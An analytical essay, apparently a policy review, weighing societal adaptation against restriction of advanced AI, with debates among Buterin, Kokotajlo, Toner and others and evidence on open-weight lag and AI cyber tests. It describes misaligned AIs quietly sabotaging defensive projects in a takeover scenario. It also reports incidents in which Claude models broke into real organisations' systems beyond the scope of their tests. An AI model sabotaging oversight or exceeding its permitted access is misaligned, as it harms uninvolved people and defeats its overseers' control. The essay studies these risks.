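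He does not promise that humans would win outright, but suggests that a high chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. This deterrence depends on three conditions: local authorities must run physical security without all being controlled by Consensus-1, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

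Kokotajlo gives the best reply, which is that the scenario does include plenty of new defensive technology. But by then the leading AI companies have bought, partnered with or crushed their rivals, so misaligned AIs do almost all the work on it. These AIs can fund impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop a takeover. The second-best AIs can't be trusted either, because rival developers raced just as hard and their systems are also misaligned.

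Tom Davidson, commenting on the same page, suggested a way to catch such sabotage. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the AI's list lacked a great idea, the company could treat that as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought the staff wouldn't be able to tell sabotage from a reasonable difference in priorities. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the staff would have far more leverage over their own AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected the leadership to trust it.

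Kokotajlo has the better of this argument if power becomes as concentrated as the scenario says, because defences such as air filters are not much help if an adversary designs them. Buterin comes close to saying this himself, since he thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. They disagree mainly about how likely that is, and whether a rival a few months behind could still mount a defence. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably decisive, while Davidson thinks it matters less because an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years. The exchange also shows that Buterin strongly favours decentralisation both as a political preference and because his defences would not work without it.

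### Liability and the soft pause

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that there may be no time to build all these defences if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. The 2023 essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence, but the *d/acc* review makes two proposals.

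The first is legal liability. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, but some are too poor or too anonymous to pay for a catastrophe. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. His more original suggestion is to hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while carrying out a catastrophic action, which would give organisations a strong reason to patch their systems.

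An adaptation scheme might compensate the hospital after the attack, whereas under Buterin's liability rule it could have to pay if an AI used its computers to cause a larger disaster. A rich technology company could respond to that threat by improving its security, but a hospital with no money for new software might go bankrupt. Liability would work for such a hospital only with some public funding.

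The second proposal is a fallback in case liability is not enough. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military affiliation. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own data centres. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

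Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a surprising amount of central power for an advocate of decentralisation to accept. Presumably the arrangement appeals to him because none of them could use that power to keep its own machines running.

The soft pause is a capability-modifying intervention in the 2024 paper's terms, so Buterin, like Bernardi and his co-authors, wants restriction as well as defence. He calls both of his proposals temporary stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. In July 2025 he still favoured slowing superintelligence down, ideally through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but he expected military-adjacent actors, whom he considers the main source of risk, to push hard for an exemption.

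## Whether adaptation can replace control of the most capable AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents adaptation as a complement to restriction, not a replacement for it, so criticism of "adaptation instead of control" addresses a position that neither Bernardi nor his co-authors hold. But if restriction weakens over time, as they expect, society will have to rely more on adaptation each year. It is therefore fair to ask how much adaptation could handle, and other writers have given very different answers.

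### Three views on restriction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want the most restriction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose nonproliferation, a policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from people who might misuse them, based on controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license sales of high-end AI chips and track where the chips go. AI companies would guard their models' weights well enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees, though not the best state spies. Companies would also build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are. The three also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

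They doubt that defenders can catch up, partly because of what they call "patch lag". Operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because they can't switch the system off or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. Warning them about a new threat does not make the repair possible.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with them about the danger in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), but she objects to trying to contain a capability indefinitely. She would accept a limited delay and use the time to prepare.

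Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want the least restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Before any such intervention, they would fund resilience measures, such as security testing for schools and hospitals and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

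Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time. In practice, their position is not far from Toner's. All three are further from Hendrycks, with whom they disagree about how long a restriction can last.

### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to restrict. One is the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given moment. Training those models keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies with enormous computing clusters can do it, and a regulator can find them. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first developer to reach that level may spend a fortune, but the cost then falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster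 can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Misuse is a problem of the second kind, because a terrorist needs only a good enough model, not the best one. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls can limit how many companies train frontier models, but they can't stop somebody from using eight chips in a basement.

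Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that they never promised a perfect barrier, and that a delay of even a few years would be valuable if the alternative is an engineered pandemic. This is a good argument for the virology agreement. But the agreement would have to bind China, whose developers release some of the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to cooperate out of self-preservation, as the Soviet Union did on weapons of mass destruction. Such cooperation seems more plausible on pathogens, which threaten everyone, than on general coding ability that is also useful for hacking.

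Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. People can lengthen this period by forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its spread.

As an invented example, suppose tests show that a new model can break into the control systems of water plants, and an equally capable open-weight model will be released 11 months later. Replacing the vulnerable equipment takes 18 months, so even if work starts at once, the plants will be exposed for 7 months after the release. A warning 4 months earlier would cut the exposure to 3 months, and also delaying the release by 3 months would remove it. If the operators ignored the warning for a year, neither change would be enough.

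### How long the buffer is

Toner admits the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and political turmoil.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a common index. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December.

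Open-weight models appear to lag further behind in hacking ability than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber skills kept by the research group Epoch AI, which puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found an earlier gap of 8–10 months on tests with private questions, against 4–6 months on public ones. Some developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the usual figures understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

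None of these figures exactly measures Toner's buffer. The buffer can start before a closed model goes on sale, since companies test models privately and forecasters may see a capability coming. It can end early if criminals get round a closed model's safeguards, or late if they can't afford the hardware to run an open one. Still, the estimates are all less than a year. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the short gap counts against restriction, because a delay of only a few months doesn't justify so much government power. But a few months is also not long to secure a country's hospitals, so the short gap is a problem for resilience too.

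The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly AI models are getting better at cyberattacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), also from AISI, reports that both OpenAI models compromised this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

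Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an attacker with an open-weight model would not face safeguards either, and many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the most capable models at hacking, one that can match this result will arrive by about the middle of 2027. An 18-month repair programme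 that began in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028, about a year later.

Supporters of adaptation can answer that the test is the early warning Toner asked for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to it by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. In the meantime, defenders can use the frontier models, and they know their own systems better than an outsider does. Kapoor and Narayanan add that society has absorbed something similar before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have outperformed people at finding certain software flaws, and they ended up mainly helping defenders.

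That precedent is weaker now. The older tools found flaws, but the Astra models also ran experiments, repaired their own tools and moved through a whole network without human help. Defenders also have to use their advantage before it expires, which creates other problems.

### Repairing in a hurry

In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Some commentators blamed the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), gives only limited support for this. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft traced its own to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. The NSA's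 outage is the clearest case, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patches for flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, had stopped some systems from restarting. The NSA itself mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. In the water-plant example, faster patching might shorten the time the plant is exposed, but it might also stop the plant from working.

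One response is to patch fewer flaws. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or under 1.4%. An organisation that fixed those first could test each repair properly, but nobody has the full list in advance, and the share may rise as attacks become easier to write. Delaying fixes is also dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used an open-weight model to turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

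This argument supports remedies more than it supports giving up on adaptation, because a backup system helps after a botched patch as well as after a break-in. Nathan Lambert is less worried. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he thought reports of strained emergency responders, after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, looked like "the system working". He may be right, but strained responders have less capacity to handle the next wave.

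### When nothing has spread

So far the danger has come from people misusing AI they have obtained. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help with them.

Bernardi and his co-authors address loss of control, but concentrate on a gradual version in which companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because AI seems cheaper or better, until nobody can oversee those decisions effectively. To avoid this, regulators could bar automation from some high-stakes roles until the systems had passed something like a drug trial. As a defence, laws could require human oversight of certain decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles,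 much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain why that remedy might come too late. Once markets and infrastructure run on AI, people would lose their livelihoods if it were switched off, and they may no longer have the skills to do its work themselves. The best answer is to set the limits early, while they would cause little disruption.

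Bernardi and co-authors also list heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people cannot supervise them, among their defences. This is hard to fit into their framework, because it changes how the model is developed and so changes the model itself. Even if such research changes only what a model tends to do and not its capabilities, the same is true of training a model to refuse harmful requests, which they class as capability-modifying. Research that gives human overseers better tools for checking an AI's work could still count as adaptation. The rest is control of the model, so their plan for this risk still relies on control.

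Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Because the models were running in the developer's own tests, the incidents did not depend on diffusion, and the owners of those systems had no buffer. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest.

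A separate AISI test had a similar result, although this time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

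Adaptation had some use here. A well-secured organisation is harder to break into, whatever is attacking it. Public incident reports, which Bernardi and his co-authors recommend, let others learn from the failures. AISI also no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Cutting off that access may count as adaptation, because the paper's definition of avoidance includes limiting an AI system's access to resources it needs to do harm. Most people would call it control, though, and only the testers could have done it.

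Everyone also survived these failures. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about AI systems that take over AI research entirely. If that made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. They want continual monitoring and correction because they do not expect a one-off technical fix to work. This resembles Bernardi's adaptation cycle, but the people running it would be inside the AI project. Outside defences might contain a weak system that escaped, but it would be reckless to depend on them against a system that could improve faster than the defenders could respond.

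### Who would do the adapting

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that dependence weakens, and institutions may gradually serve human interests less well, even if no AI system rebels. For example, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might be slow to limit automation. Adaptation would then depend on institutions with much less reason to adapt.

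But control depends on the same institutions. A state that no longer answers to its citizens is unlikely to enforce nonproliferation for their benefit, and restricting AI to a few approved companies could concentrate power further. Whichever policy a government prefers, Kulveit and colleagues have given it a reason to protect people's influence early, for example by limiting automation in high-stakes roles.

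A more immediate problem is that governments are doing little to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that policy on resilience has been "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements and audits. They blame accumulated veto points and procedures. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a handful of companies.

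This candid admission damages their case. They compare nonproliferation as governments would actually carry it out, with overreach and leaks, to resilience as governments ought to carry it out. There is also little evidence on whether many resilience measures work against AI.

Their best reply is that resilience helps even when it is incomplete, whereas nonproliferation depends on a single barrier that one cheaper way to train models could remove everywhere at once. A town that secures its water plant is safer whether or not Congress passes a law, and Toner points out that local governments and companies can start without an international agreement. The argument works well for cyberattacks, although attackers may move on to the next town. It is less convincing for a pandemic, because the disease can spread from a country that neglected its defences to one that did not.
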